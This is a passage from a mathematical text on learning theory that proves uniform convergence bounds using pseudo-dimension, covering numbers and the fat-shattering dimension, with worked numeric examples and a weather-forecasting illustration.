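Let A(g) be the average of g on the sample z₁, …, zₘ, and let E[g] be the expectation of g. We need to bound the probability that |A(g) − E[g]| > ε for some g in G. Sauer's bound does not apply directly, because it covers only finitely many points and E[g] depends on the whole distribution.

*A second sample.* We draw another m examples z′₁, …, z′ₘ, used only in the proof, and write A′(g) for the average on them. If the first sample has a function with |A(g) − E[g]| > ε, pick one. This choice does not depend on the second sample. The variance of A′(g) is at most H²/(4m), so by Chebyshev's inequality A′(g) is more than ε/2 away from E[g] with probability at most H²/(mε²). This is at most 1/2 once m ≥ 2H²/ε². With probability at least 1/2, then, the two averages differ by more than ε/2, which gives

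P( some g has |A(g) − E[g]| > ε ) ≤ 2·P( some g has |A(g) − A′(g)| > ε/2 ).

The right-hand side involves the values of g at only 2m points.

*Random swaps.* As in the bound from Rademacher complexity, we can exchange zᵢ with z′ᵢ at random for each i without changing the probability on the right. Now hold the 2m examples fixed, so that only the exchanges are random. The difference between the averages becomes

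D(g) = (1/m)·Σᵢ σᵢ(g(zᵢ) − g(z′ᵢ)),

where the signs σᵢ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. It remains to show that |D(g)| > ε/2 is unlikely for every fixed set of 2m examples.

*A finite cover.* For one function this is easy, but G may be infinite, so we replace it by a finite *cover*. The earlier covers had to be accurate at every sample point, but here accuracy on average is enough, so we measure the distance between two functions g and h by the average of |g − h| over the 2m points. The *covering number* N(α) is the size of the smallest cover of radius α.

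If h is within α of g, then D(h) differs from D(g) by at most 2α, because D is a sum over 2m points divided by m. With α = ε/8, the difference is at most ε/4, so if |D(g)| > ε/2, some function h in the cover has |D(h)| > ε/4.

*The size of the cover.* A set of functions is α-separated if every two of them are more than α apart, and the *packing number* M(α) is the size of the largest α-separated subset of G. Packing numbers and covering numbers satisfy

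M(2α) ≤ N(α) ≤ M(α).

The first inequality holds because two functions within α of the same member of a cover are at most 2α apart. The second holds because every g in G is within α of some member of a largest α-separated set, since otherwise we could add g to the set. For the constant functions with values in [0,1] and α = 0.1, the three numbers are 5, 5 and 10.

Packing numbers are easier to bound because we can look for thresholds that distinguish separated functions. *Learning Internal Representations* attributes the link between pseudo-dimension and covers to Pollard. A simple version of the argument follows.

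Take M functions that are α-separated. Choose one of the 2m points at random and a threshold uniformly from [0, H]. The threshold falls between the values of two given functions with probability equal to their distance divided by H, which is more than α/H. The probability that k independent choices all fail to separate the two functions is therefore at most exp(−kα/H). There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so some k choices separate every pair if

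(M²/2)·exp(−kα/H) ≤ 1.

The smallest such k is at most (2H/α)·ln M, provided that α ≤ H·ln 2. On these k points and thresholds all M functions have different patterns. Write d for Pdim(G), which we take to be at least 1. By Sauer's bound,

M ≤ (ek/d)^d ≤ ( 2eH·ln M / (αd) )^d.

(If k < d, then M ≤ 2ᵏ, which is smaller than the final bound below.) To solve for M, put u = M^{1/d}, so that u ≤ (2eH/α)·ln u. Since ln u ≤ (2/e)·√u for every positive u, it follows that √u ≤ 4H/α, and hence

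N(α) ≤ M(α) ≤ (4H/α)^{2d}.

The number of sample points has dropped out. At the radius α = ε/8 that the proof needs,

ln N(ε/8) ≤ 2d·ln(32H/ε).  **← ln(H/ε) enters here**

The factor appears because the cover must distinguish functions at a distance proportional to ε, so its size grows like a power of H/ε. The original proof for binary classes has no such step. There, M is the growth function N(2m), which increases with m, and the logarithm appears only when we solve for m.

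*The union bound.* For one function h in the cover, the terms of D(h) are independent, have mean zero and lie between −H and H. Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|D(h)| > ε/4) ≤ 2·exp(−mε²/(32H²)).

Adding these probabilities over the cover, and including the factor of 2 from the second sample, we get

P( some g has |A(g) − E[g]| > ε ) ≤ 4·(32H/ε)^{2d}·exp(−mε²/(32H²)).

*Solving for m.* The right-hand side is at most δ when

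m ≥ (32H²/ε²)·( 2d·ln(32H/ε) + ln(4/δ) ).

This also guarantees m ≥ 2H²/ε², which the first step required, and completes the proof.

A sharper bound on the cover replaces the exponent 2d by d. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), which analyses a method for building predictors in stages, uses one to show that, for forecasts in [0,1] from a class of pseudo-dimension d, the probability of a deviation of at least ε is at most

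4e(d+1)·(32e/ε)^d·exp(−ε²m/32).

A cover of the forecasts at radius ε/16 is enough for this bound under squared loss, because squared losses differ by at most twice as much as the forecasts. The proof then solves for the sample size

m ≥ (32/ε²)·( ln(4/δ) + 1 + ln(d+1) + d·ln(32e/ε) ),

with the logarithm multiplying d in the last term. The final statement of the theorem is Õ((d + ln(1/δ))/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

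The constants are large. Linear formulas with ten coefficients and no constant term have pseudo-dimension at most 10 after clipping. For an excess risk of 0.1 with δ = 0.05, the deviations must be at most 0.05, and the last sample-size formula requires about 1.05 million examples. Counting the formulas with 32-bit coefficients gave a bound of 45,100 examples. Counting gives the smaller bound as long as each coefficient has fewer than about 760 bits. The pseudo-dimension is more useful when we cannot count the functions, or when we want to know how the sample size depends on ε and d.

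### A shorter proof from the binary theorem

Lange and colleagues derive the standard bound in a few lines by rounding. For functions with values in [0, H], their argument uses the thresholds tⱼ = jε/4, for j = 1, …, K, where K is the largest integer not above 4H/ε. Rounding g(x) down to a multiple of ε/4 gives

ḡ(x) = (ε/4)·(number of j with g(x) ≥ tⱼ).

The rounded function is therefore a sum of K binary functions, each with weight ε/4. For a fixed threshold tⱼ, the binary functions that arise from G have VC dimension at most Pdim(G), because shattering with a common threshold is a special case of pseudo-shattering.

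We apply the binary theorem at each threshold with accuracy ε/(2H) and failure probability δ/K. By the union bound, all the frequencies are accurate at once with probability at least 1−δ. The weights add up to at most H, so the average of ḡ is within ε/2 of its expectation. Rounding changes the average and the expectation by at most ε/4 each, so the total error is at most ε.

For a class with H = 1 and pseudo-dimension 10, at ε = δ = 0.05, this proof requires about 1.88 million examples when it uses the original Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality at each threshold. The proof by covers requires 1.71 million. Neither calculation optimises how it divides the error, so the difference means little.

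The dependence on ε can be better than in the first proof. If we use the optimal binary theorem, which has no logarithm, the K thresholds only add ln K to the confidence term. The sample size is then of order

(H/ε)²·( Pdim(G) + ln(H/ε) + ln(1/δ) ),

where the logarithm no longer multiplies the dimension. Of course, this relies on the harder proof of the optimal binary theorem.

When we start from a class of forecasts, rounding gives no cover that we could carry over to the losses, so we have to apply rounding to the loss class directly. For absolute or squared loss, our earlier bound on the dimension of that class is almost five times the pseudo-dimension of the forecasts. Covering the forecasts avoids most of this increase, because carrying the cover over to the losses only requires a smaller radius.

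The thresholds must also be fixed in advance. The functions f_k above have pseudo-dimension 1, but thresholding each one at its own height produces a binary class with infinite VC dimension, for which the binary theorem gives no bound.

### Why the pseudo-dimension need not be finite

The standard bound shows that a finite pseudo-dimension is sufficient for uniform convergence, but it is not necessary. Non-decreasing functions have infinite pseudo-dimension, yet their averages converge uniformly. This follows from the proof by rounding, which uses only the VC dimension at each common threshold, which is 1 for these functions.

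Binary classes have no such gap, because two functions that disagree at a point differ there by 1. Pseudo-shattering requires functions to fall on opposite sides of a threshold, but they may be arbitrarily close to it. This is why the class of all functions within one millionth of 0.5, which seemed too rich after a cut at 0.5, also has infinite pseudo-dimension.

That class converges uniformly only at accuracies coarser than about a millionth. Alon and colleagues give an example that converges at every accuracy. Their class contains every function f on the positive integers with 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ e⁻ˣ. Thresholds of e⁻ˣ/2 show that its pseudo-dimension is infinite. They deduce uniform convergence from a general theorem, but for this class a direct calculation is enough. Let p(x) be the probability of the integer x and p̂(x) its frequency in the sample. For every f in the class,

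|A(f) − E[f]| ≤ Σₓ e⁻ˣ·|p̂(x) − p(x)|.

The expected value of |p̂(x) − p(x)| is at most √(p(x)/m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expectation of the whole sum is at most

(1/√m)·√(Σₓ e⁻²ˣ)·√(Σₓ p(x)) = 1/√(m(e² − 1)) < 0.4/√m.

This holds for every distribution. With 64 examples, the expected largest deviation over the class is below 0.05, while the standard bound gives no finite sample size.

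The fat-shattering dimension addresses this by requiring a minimum gap γ between the values that count as above and those that count as below. *Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019), a textbook in Portuguese, describes it as a collection of values, one for each scale γ. The pseudo-dimension is the supremum of these values, because any finite set that a class pseudo-shatters has some positive smallest gap. In the example of Alon and colleagues, the functions can differ by γ at x only if e⁻ˣ ≥ γ. At most ln(1/γ) integers x satisfy this, so the dimension is finite at every scale but grows without bound as γ tends to zero.

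## Fat-shattering dimension: counting only differences that matter

The fat-shattering dimension builds the minimum gap γ > 0 into the definition of shattering, so that smaller differences do not count.

### Shattering with a gap

A class F *γ-shatters* the points x₁, …, x_d if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_d such that, for every subset E of {1, …, d}, some function f in F satisfies

f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 for i in E, and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 for i not in E.

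The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written fat_γ(F), is the size of the largest set that F γ-shatters, or infinity if F γ-shatters arbitrarily large sets.

On the forecaster's scale, where 0 stands for −10 °C and 1 for 40 °C, a gap of γ = 0.1 is five degrees. Take two days with thresholds of 10 °C and 20 °C. To shatter them with this gap, the class must contain formulas that forecast either at least 12.5 °C or at most 7.5 °C for the first day, and either at least 22.5 °C or at most 17.5 °C for the second, in all four combinations.

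A class γ-shatters a single point exactly when two of its functions differ there by at least γ, since the threshold can go midway between them. So fat_γ(F) = 0 means any two functions in F are less than γ apart at every point. The class of all functions within one millionth of 0.5 has infinite pseudo-dimension, but its fat-shattering dimension is 0 at every scale above two millionths.

Kearns and Schapire introduced the gap to learning theory because they wanted a lower bound on sample size, and the pseudo-dimension does not give one. Their example is the class of all functions from a set X to the two values ½ − w and ½ + w. This class pseudo-shatters all of X, yet a learner can output the constant ½, which is within w of every function in the class, without seeing any data. They proved that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of points shattered with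 the gap, provided that the learner's allowed error is small enough relative to the gap. They left open how to use the gap in upper bounds.

The idea is older. Aiyer and colleagues point to its use in approximation theory by Lorentz and by Tikhomirov, who attributed it to Kolmogorov.

### Two conventions for the scale

Here γ is the whole distance between the high and low values. Many papers use γ for the distance from the threshold to either side, which is half as large. The table shows how to convert their notation.

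| Source | High and low values | Notation in the source | Notation here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Schapire | f > r + w, f < r − w | shattering of width w | fat_2w, apart from the strict inequalities |
| Alon, Ben-David and colleagues | f ≥ r + γ, f ≤ r − γ | P_γ-dimension | fat_2γ |
| *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* | f ≥ r + γ, f ≤ r − γ | fat_γ | fat_2γ |
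| Aiyer and colleagues | f ≥ r + γ/2, f ≤ r − γ/2 | fat_γ | fat_γ |
| Alon, Hanneke and colleagues | f ≥ r + γ/2, f ≤ r − γ/2 | fat_γ | fat_γ |

The strict inequalities matter only at a scale where the dimension jumps. The class with values ½ − w and ½ + w has a gap of exactly 2w, so fat_2w is infinite if X is infinite. Under the strict definition, however, the class shatters no points at width w.

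The range of the functions can introduce another factor of two. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues work with values between −1 and 1. Rescaling such a class to [0,1] halves every difference, so their scale γ becomes γ/2.

### How it relates to the other dimensions

*The dimension never rises as γ grows.* If F γ-shatters some points and γ′ is smaller than γ, then F also γ′-shatters them with the same thresholds and functions. Hence fat_γ(F) ≤ fat_γ′(F).

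*The fat-shattering dimension is at most the pseudo-dimension.* A value of at least rᵢ + γ/2 is above rᵢ, and a value of at most rᵢ − γ/2 is below it, so F pseudo-shatters any set that it γ-shatters. If Pdim(F) is a finite number d, the two dimensions are equal at every sufficiently small scale γ. This is because finitely many functions are enough to pseudo-shatter d points, so the smallest gap between their values above and below each rᵢ is positive.

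For a class with values 0 and 1, the fat-shattering dimension equals the VC dimension whenever 0 < γ ≤ 1. If every threshold is ½, the values 0 and 1 are both ½ away from it, which is at least γ/2, so every set that the class shatters in the binary sense is also γ-shattered. The fat-shattering dimension can't be larger than the VC dimension, because it is at most the pseudo-dimension, which equals the VC dimension for a binary class. In the half-gap convention, the equality holds only up to γ = ½.

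*Small changes to the functions shift the scale slightly.* Suppose every function in a class G is within η of some function in F at every point, and γ > 2η. If G γ-shatters a set, replace each function that realises a pattern by its neighbour in F. High values fall by at most η and low values rise by at most η, so a gap of at least γ − 2η remains. Therefore

fat_γ(G) ≤ fat_{γ−2η}(F).

Rounding every forecast to the nearest thousandth moves it by at most 0.0005, so the rounded class's fat-shattering dimension at scale 0.1 is at most that of the original class at scale 0.099. Aiyer and colleagues use a bound of this kind when they replace a class with one that takes finitely many values. The pseudo-dimension can change much more under small perturbations, since it is 0 for the class containing only the constant function 0.5 and infinite for the class of all functions within a millionth of it.

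### One threshold for all points

Let V_γ(F) be the largest number of points that F γ-shatters with the same threshold at every point. Without a gap, the common-threshold dimension says little about the pseudo-dimension. For non-decreasing functions, the former is 1 and the latter is infinite. With a gap, the two versions control each other. For functions with values in [0,1] and 0 < γ ≤ 1, a lemma of Alon, Ben-David and colleagues becomes, in the total-gap convention,

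V_γ(F) ≤ fat_γ(F) ≤ (2⌈1/γ⌉ − 1) · V_{γ/2}(F),

where ⌈1/γ⌉ is 1/γ rounded up to a whole number.

The left inequality holds because a common threshold is a special case of separate ones. The right one follows from the pigeonhole principle. Suppose F γ-shatters d points with thresholds r₁, …, r_d. All values lie in [0,1], so every threshold lies between γ/2 and 1 − γ/2. At most 2⌈1/γ⌉ − 1 intervals of length γ/2 cover this range, and one of them must contain at least d/(2⌈1/γ⌉ − 1) of the thresholds. Let α be the midpoint of that interval. Each threshold in it is within γ/4 of α, so

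f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 implies f(xᵢ) ≥ α + γ/4,
f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 implies f(xᵢ) ≤ α − γ/4.

F therefore shatters the corresponding points at scale γ/2 with the single threshold α. At γ = 0.1, the factor 2⌈1/γ⌉ − 1 is 19, so a class that shatters 190 points at that scale with separate thresholds shatters at least ten of them at scale 0.05 with a common threshold. For non-decreasing functions, V_{γ/2} is 1, so their fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most 2⌈1/γ⌉ − 1.

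With shorter intervals, the scale can fall by less than half. Intervals of length s reduce the gap from γ to γ − s, and s can be as small as we like if we use more intervals. At γ = 0.1, 90 intervals of length 0.01 cover the range of possible thresholds and leave a gap of 0.09. Aiyer and colleagues use these shorter intervals to show that if fat_γ is infinite, F shatters arbitrarily large sets with a common threshold at every scale below γ. Therefore, one version of the dimension is finite at every scale exactly when the other is.

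### A class with infinite pseudo-dimension and small fat-shattering dimension

An example from Alon, Ben-David and colleagues shows how much difference the gap can make. The class F of all functions f on the positive integers with 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ e⁻ˣ has infinite pseudo-dimension.

Now fix γ ≤ 1. Two functions in F can differ by γ at x only if x ≤ ln(1/γ), so no set that F γ-shatters can contain a larger integer. Conversely, F γ-shatters all the integers up to ln(1/γ) together. Put the threshold at e⁻ˣ/2 and, for each subset E of these integers, use the function that equals e⁻ˣ on E and 0 elsewhere. Each value clears its threshold by e⁻ˣ/2 ≥ γ/2. Writing ⌊u⌋ for u rounded down, we get

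fat_γ(F) = ⌊ln(1/γ)⌋.

At γ = 0.02, ln 50 ≈ 3.91 and the dimension is 3. A threshold r at x must satisfy 0.01 ≤ r ≤ e⁻ˣ − 0.01 to leave enough room on both sides:

| x | Largest possible value, e⁻ˣ | Thresholds that work at γ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.010 to 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.010 to 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.010 to 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.018 | none |

The points 1, 2 and 3 could even share the threshold 0.01. More generally, γ/2 works as a common threshold for every point in the shattered set, so V_γ(F) = fat_γ(F) for this class. Without the gap, the common-threshold dimension is infinite too, because e⁻ⁿ is a common threshold for the points 1, …, n. So neither of the older dimensions can be used to show that this class converges uniformly.

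Each additional point requires a scale smaller by a factor of e. Even at γ = 0.000001, the dimension is only 13. Replacing e⁻ˣ with another upper limit that decreases to zero changes the rate of growth, since the dimension is the number of integers at which the limit is at least γ. With the limit 1/x, the dimension is ⌊1/γ⌋, or 50 at γ = 0.02. With the limit 1/log₂(x + 1), it is ⌊2^{1/γ}⌋ − 1, or about 10¹⁵ at the same scale. All three classes have finite dimension at every scale, but a sample size proportional to the dimension would be practical only for the first two. In *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, Bartlett, Long and Williamson (1994) call the dimension as a function of scale the fat-shattering function. They give results that depend on whether this function grows polynomially.

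### The critical scale

Some classes have infinite dimension at every scale that their range allows. One example is the class F of all functions from an infinite set to [0,1]. On any finite set of points, with every threshold at ½, the functions in F with values 0 and 1 produce every pattern with a gap of 1, so fat_γ(F) is infinite for all γ ≤ 1. The same argument works for the lookup tables on which ERM failed earlier, because shattering a finite set requires only functions that are 0 except at finitely many readings.

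Other classes have infinite dimension only at fine scales. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues build one by adding arbitrary small fluctuations to a simple class. Rescaled to [0,1], their construction starts with a binary class H of VC dimension d ≥ 1 and a number γ₀ between 0 and 1. Each input has two parts, x and t, where t is a number in [0,1], and F contains the functions

f(x, t) = (1 − γ₀)·h(x) + γ₀·b(t),

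where h is any function in H and b is any measurable function with values strictly between 0 and 1. The forecaster might use a simple rule h to separate warm days from cold ones and then add a correction of less than γ₀ that depends on the pressure reading t in a completely arbitrary way.

At scales below γ₀, the corrections alone shatter sets of any size. We fix h and x, choose any number of different values of t, and set every threshold to (1 − γ₀)·h(x) + γ₀/2. Choosing b(t) close to 1 or 0 at each t then produces every pattern, with a gap as close to γ₀ as we like.

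At scale γ₀ and above, the corrections no longer help. Suppose F shatters some points at such a scale, and compare a function f that is high at one of them with a function f′ that is low there. Write h, b and h′, b′ for their parts. Then

γ₀ ≤ f(x, t) − f′(x, t) = (1 − γ₀)·(h(x) − h′(x)) + γ₀·(b(t) − b′(t)).

The last term is less than γ₀, so h(x) − h′(x) must be positive, which means h(x) = 1 and h′(x) = 0. The binary parts therefore produce the same patterns on the x values as the full functions do on the points, so H shatters those x values and the dimension is at most d. It equals d at every scale from γ₀ up to, but not including, 1, because we can pair d values of x that H shatters with different values of t, and choose b close to 1 where h is 1 and close to 0 where h is 0.

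The *critical scale* of a class marks this change:

γ* = inf{γ > 0 : fat_γ(F) < ∞}.

The dimension never rises as γ grows, so it is infinite at every scale below the critical scale γ* and finite at every scale above it. The critical scale is γ₀ for the class with fluctuations and 1 for the class of all functions from an infinite set to [0,1]. It is 0 for the functions bounded by e⁻ˣ and for every class of finite pseudo-dimension. Using a common threshold gives the same critical scale, by the pigeonhole argument above. We prove in the next section that the classes with γ* = 0 are exactly those that converge uniformly.

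The dimension at γ* itself can be finite or infinite. In the class with fluctuations, fat_γ₀ is d because b cannot reach 0 or 1. If we allow b to take these values, the corrections can produce a gap of exactly γ₀, and fat_γ₀ becomes infinite, while the dimension is still d at every scale strictly between γ₀ and 1. Theorems at a fixed scale therefore have to specify whether the dimension must be finite at that scale or only above it. Aiyer and colleagues characterise uniform convergence up to an error of γ by requiring a finite dimension at every scale above γ. The sample bound of Alon, Hanneke and colleagues assumes a finite dimension at γ itself.

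Nor does the dimension have to jump from a small number to infinity. Aiyer and colleagues give an example in which it grows without bound as the scale approaches γ* from above. In a slightly modified version, the class contains all functions on the positive integers with

0 ≤ f(x) ≤ γ* + 1/log₂(x + 1).

The dimension is 1,023 at scale γ* + 0.1 and 1,048,575 at γ* + 0.05. It is infinite at γ*, because every integer then leaves enough room for the gap.

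## Why finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale is equivalent to uniform convergence

In 1993 Noga Alon, Shai Ben-David, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and David Haussler found the combinatorial condition that decides which bounded classes converge uniformly. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues published the full version of the theorem in 1997:

A class F of functions with values in [0,1] converges uniformly if and only if fat_γ(F) is finite for every γ > 0.

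The condition holds exactly when the critical scale γ* is 0. The class of functions bounded by e⁻ˣ and the class of non-decreasing functions both satisfy it, although both have infinite pseudo-dimension. The common-threshold dimension V_γ can replace fat_γ in the theorem, by the earlier pigeonhole argument.

Probabilists call these classes uniform Glivenko–Cantelli classes. The name comes from a 1933 theorem, which Alon, Hanneke and colleagues describe as uniform convergence for the rays x ≤ t on the real line. The fraction of the sample at or below t approaches the true probability for all t at once, so a large enough sample gives a good estimate of the whole distribution function.

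### A large shattered set defeats every sample

Suppose fat_γ(F) is infinite for some γ. Then for any sample size m, there is a distribution such that, for every sample of size m, some function in F has an empirical mean that differs from its true mean by almost γ.

The calculation is simplest when the shattered points share a threshold α. Take d such points, with d much larger than m, and let the distribution be uniform over them. A sample contains at most m of the d points. Because F shatters the whole set, some f in F is at most α − γ/2 at every point in the sample and at least α + γ/2 at all the others. If A(f) is the sample average, then

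A(f) ≤ α − γ/2,
E[f] ≥ (1 − m/d)(α + γ/2) ≥ α + γ/2 − m/d.

The second line uses f ≥ 0 at the sampled points and α + γ/2 ≤ 1. The expectation therefore exceeds the sample average by at least γ − m/d. On the forecaster's scale, with γ = 0.1, m = 1,000 and d = 100,000, some formula's mean forecast over the archive is at least 4.5 °C below its true mean, whichever days the archive contains. A larger archive doesn't help, because we can then choose a larger shattered set.

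When thresholds differ from point to point, the sample may fall on points with high thresholds, and a function that is low there may still have a large sample average. We avoid this by choosing the direction after seeing the sample. Let r̄ be the average of all d thresholds, and r_S the average threshold over the sample, counting repeated points as often as they occur.

If r_S ≤ r̄, take a function that is low on the sample and high elsewhere. Its sample average is at most r_S − γ/2 ≤ r̄ − γ/2. If it were high at all d points, its expectation would be at least r̄ + γ/2. It is low on at most m points, each of which lowers the expectation by at most 1/d, so E[f] ≥ r̄ + γ/2 − m/d. If r_S > r̄, take a function that is high on the sample and low elsewhere, and the same calculation applies with the signs reversed. In both cases the gap is again at least γ − m/d. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues instead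 deduce the general case from the case of a common threshold by the pigeonhole argument, which halves the scale and gives a gap close to γ/2. This suffices because the theorem only requires the gap to stay away from zero.

The construction also gives a lower bound on the sample size when the dimension is finite. With γ = 2ε and d = fat_{2ε}(F), the gap exceeds ε on every sample of size m < εd, so uniform convergence to accuracy ε takes at least ε·fat_{2ε}(F) examples. Uniform convergence holds for the class of functions on the positive integers with upper limit 1/log₂(x + 1), but the dimension of this class at scale 0.02 is about 10¹⁵, so accuracy 0.01 takes more than 10¹³ examples.

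### Rounding to a grid

To prove the converse, we symmetrise and then take a union bound over a small cover, as for the pseudo-dimension, but bounding the size of the cover now requires a different argument. We can no longer count above/below patterns at random thresholds, because functions may lie arbitrarily close to the thresholds and the fat-shattering dimension does not limit the number of such patterns.

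Fix n points, and measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference at these points. We want a cover of radius ε. For simplicity, assume b = 2/ε is a whole number. Divide [0,1] into b intervals of length ε/2, number them from 1 to b, and replace each value f(x) by the number of its interval. The rounded functions take values in {1, …, b}, so there can be as many as bⁿ of them on the n points, which is far too many for a union bound.

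Two values on either side of a boundary, such as 0.0999 and 0.1001, get neighbouring numbers although they hardly differ. We therefore ignore differences of one. Call two rounded functions *separated* if their numbers differ by at least 2 at some point. A class G of rounded functions *strongly shatters* a non-empty set A of points if there is a function s from A to {1, …, b} such that, for every subset E of A, some g in G satisfies

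g(x) ≥ s(x) + 1 for x in E, and g(x) ≤ s(x) − 1 for x in A but not in E.

If f and g differ by more than ε at some point, their rounded versions are separated, because the values of f and g there are more than two interval lengths apart. If the rounded class strongly shatters A, then F shatters A at scale ε/2, because the whole interval numbered s(x) lies between the high and low values at x, so its midpoint can serve as the threshold. A strongly shattered set therefore has at most fat_{ε/2}(F) points.

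### The generalised Sauer lemma

Sauer's bound limits the number of different labellings in a binary class. The corresponding result of Alon, Ben-David and colleagues limits the number of separated functions on a grid. Let G be a class of functions from n points to {1, …, b}, with b ≥ 3, and suppose that G strongly shatters no set of more than d points. Then any set of pairwise separated functions in G has fewer than

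2·(nb²)^⌈log₂ y⌉ members, where y = Σᵢ C(n, i)·bⁱ.

The sum runs from i = 1 to d, and C(n, i) is the number of sets of i points. The proof counts pairs (A, s) where G strongly shatters A with s as the witness. A set A of i points has fewer than bⁱ usable choices of s, since s(x) cannot be 1 when no function in G takes a value below 1. G therefore strongly shatters fewer than y pairs. It remains to show that a large set of separated functions would strongly shatter at least y pairs.

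Two separated functions differ by at least 2 at some point x. If s(x) lies strictly between their values at x, the functions strongly shatter {x}, which gives one pair.

We split 2k·nb² pairwise separated functions arbitrarily into k·nb² pairs. The two functions in each pair differ by at least 2 at some point, and we choose one such point for each pair. There are only n points, so at least kb² pairs have the same chosen point x.

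Each of these couples has a lower and a higher value at x. There are b(b − 1)/2 possible pairs of values, so more than 2k couples share a lower value i and a higher value j, with j ≥ i + 2. From these couples, we collect 2k functions with value i at x into a set G₁, and 2k functions with value j at x into a set G₂.

*Doubling.* All members of G₁ agree at x, so they are separated only at the other n − 1 points. The same is true of G₂. Suppose that any 2k pairwise separated functions on n − 1 points strongly shatter at least t pairs. Then G₁ and G₂ each strongly shatter at least t pairs that do not involve x. If both strongly shatter the same pair (A, s), we get a new pair by adding x to A and choosing s(x) strictly between i and j, since functions in G₁ are low at x and functions in G₂ are high. Each pair counted twice thus yields one additional pair, so the total is at least 2t.

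Multiplying the number of functions by nb² therefore doubles the number of strongly shattered pairs. Starting from two functions and repeating this step r times shows that 2(nb²)^r pairwise separated functions strongly shatter at least 2^r pairs, provided r < n. With r = ⌈log₂ y⌉, 2^r is at least y, which contradicts the upper bound. If r ≥ n, then 2(nb²)^r is larger than bⁿ, the number of all functions on the grid, so no such set exists. This proves the lemma.

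It takes about d·log₂ n doublings to reach y, and each doubling multiplies the bound by nb². For fixed b and d, the bound is therefore n^{O(d log n)}, whereas Sauer's lemma gives n^{O(d)}.

To return to F, take a largest set of functions in F that are more than ε apart. Their rounded versions are pairwise separated, and the set itself is a cover of radius ε. Write d = fat_{ε/2}(F), and let n ≥ d ≥ 1. Since y ≤ (enb/d)^d and b = 2/ε, the covering number N(ε) on any n points satisfies

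N(ε) ≤ 2·(4n/ε²)^⌈d·log₂(2en/(dε))⌉.

For ε = 0.1, d = 3 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 2⁸⁰¹, while the grid has 20¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁴³²² functions. For n = 1,000,000, the bound is about 2²⁰⁸⁷, while the grid has about 2 to the power 4.3 million functions. The logarithm of the cover's size grows so slowly with n that a union bound can work.

### The first sample bound

Alon, Ben-David and colleagues use a version of symmetrisation that they adapt from Vapnik. For m ≥ 2/ε² it gives

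P( some f in F has |A(f) − E[f]| > ε ) ≤ 12m·E[N(ε/6)]·exp(−ε²m/36),

where the covering number refers to 2m random points. A cover of radius ε/6 involves the dimension at half that scale, so now let d = fat_{ε/12}(F), and let 12/ε be a whole number. Substituting 2m for n and ε/6 for ε in the bound on the cover, we get

P( some f in F has |A(f) − E[f]| > ε ) ≤ 24m·(288m/ε²)^⌈d·log₂(24em/(dε))⌉·exp(−ε²m/36).

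For fixed ε and d, the logarithm of the factor in front of the exponential grows like ln² m, while ε²m/36 grows like m. The right-hand side therefore tends to zero, and since it does not depend on the distribution, a single sample size works for all of them. If fat_γ(F) is finite for every γ, this holds for every ε, which completes the proof of the theorem. Solving for m gives the first sample bound in terms of the fat-shattering dimension:

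m = O( (1/ε²)·( d·ln²(d/ε) + ln(1/δ) ) ), with d = fat_{ε/12}(F).

In the original paper's half-gap notation, d is the P_{ε/24}-dimension. Later proofs lowered the power of the logarithm and brought the scale closer to ε.

The original definition of a uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class is slightly stronger than uniform convergence. For a growing sample, it requires the probability that the largest deviation over F exceeds ε at size m or later to tend to zero as m increases. The failure probabilities above have a finite sum over m, so this condition also holds and the two definitions agree here.

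The bound is very loose as a practical sample size. For the functions bounded by e⁻ˣ with ε = δ = 0.05, the relevant scale is 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042, where the dimension is 5, and the explicit inequality requires about 74 million examples. The direct calculation for this class showed that the expected largest deviation is below 0.4/√m. Replacing one example changes the largest deviation by at most 1/(em), so the usual concentration argument gives a sample size of 287. The proof by covers gives a much larger number because it has to hold for every class with the same dimensions, and it loses further factors at each step.

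### The earlier entropy criterion

Richard Dudley, Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn had already characterised uniform convergence in 1991, before this theorem, using metric entropy, the logarithm of the covering number. Let Hₙ(ε) be the largest value of log₂ N(ε) over all choices of n points. They proved that F converges uniformly if and only if Hₙ(ε)/n tends to zero for every ε > 0. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had earlier proved an analogue for one fixed distribution, with the entropy averaged over samples from it.

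The combinatorial theorem implies this criterion and also restricts how the entropy can grow. If the dimension is finite at every scale, the generalised Sauer lemma gives Hₙ(ε) = O(log² n) for every ε. If fat_γ(F) is infinite for some γ, we can choose n points that F shatters at this scale, and a function for each of the 2ⁿ patterns. Any two of these functions differ by at least γ at some point, so no function can be closer than γ/2 to both. A cover of radius less than γ/2 therefore has at least 2ⁿ members, and the entropy is at least n. Hence the entropy grows either no faster than log² n at every radius or linearly at some radius. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues thus rule out a class whose entropy grows like √n, which the entropy criterion alone would allow.

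Shattering can also be easier to work with than covers. Aiyer and colleagues give an example in which inputs and functions swap roles, so each input x defines a function on F that sends f to f(x). These functions form the *dual class* of F. Suppose the forecaster draws formulas at random from a probability distribution over F and averages their forecasts. If the dual class converges uniformly, a moderate number of formulas is enough to bring this average close to the average over the whole distribution, for every set of dawn measurements at once.

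To prove that the dual class converges uniformly whenever F does, suppose that the dual class γ-shatters 2ᵏ functions from F with a common threshold α. Label these functions with the 2ᵏ strings of k zeros and ones. For each position i, shattering gives an input xᵢ at which the functions with a 1 in position i are at least α + γ/2 and the others are at most α − γ/2. The 2ᵏ functions then produce every pattern on x₁, …, x_k, so F shatters these k inputs at the same scale and with the same threshold. Hence if V_γ(F) is finite for every γ, so is V_γ of the dual class, and the dual class converges uniformly by the equivalence theorem. This argument gives a real-valued version of a bound that Patrick Assouad proved for VC dimension.

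### What follows for learning

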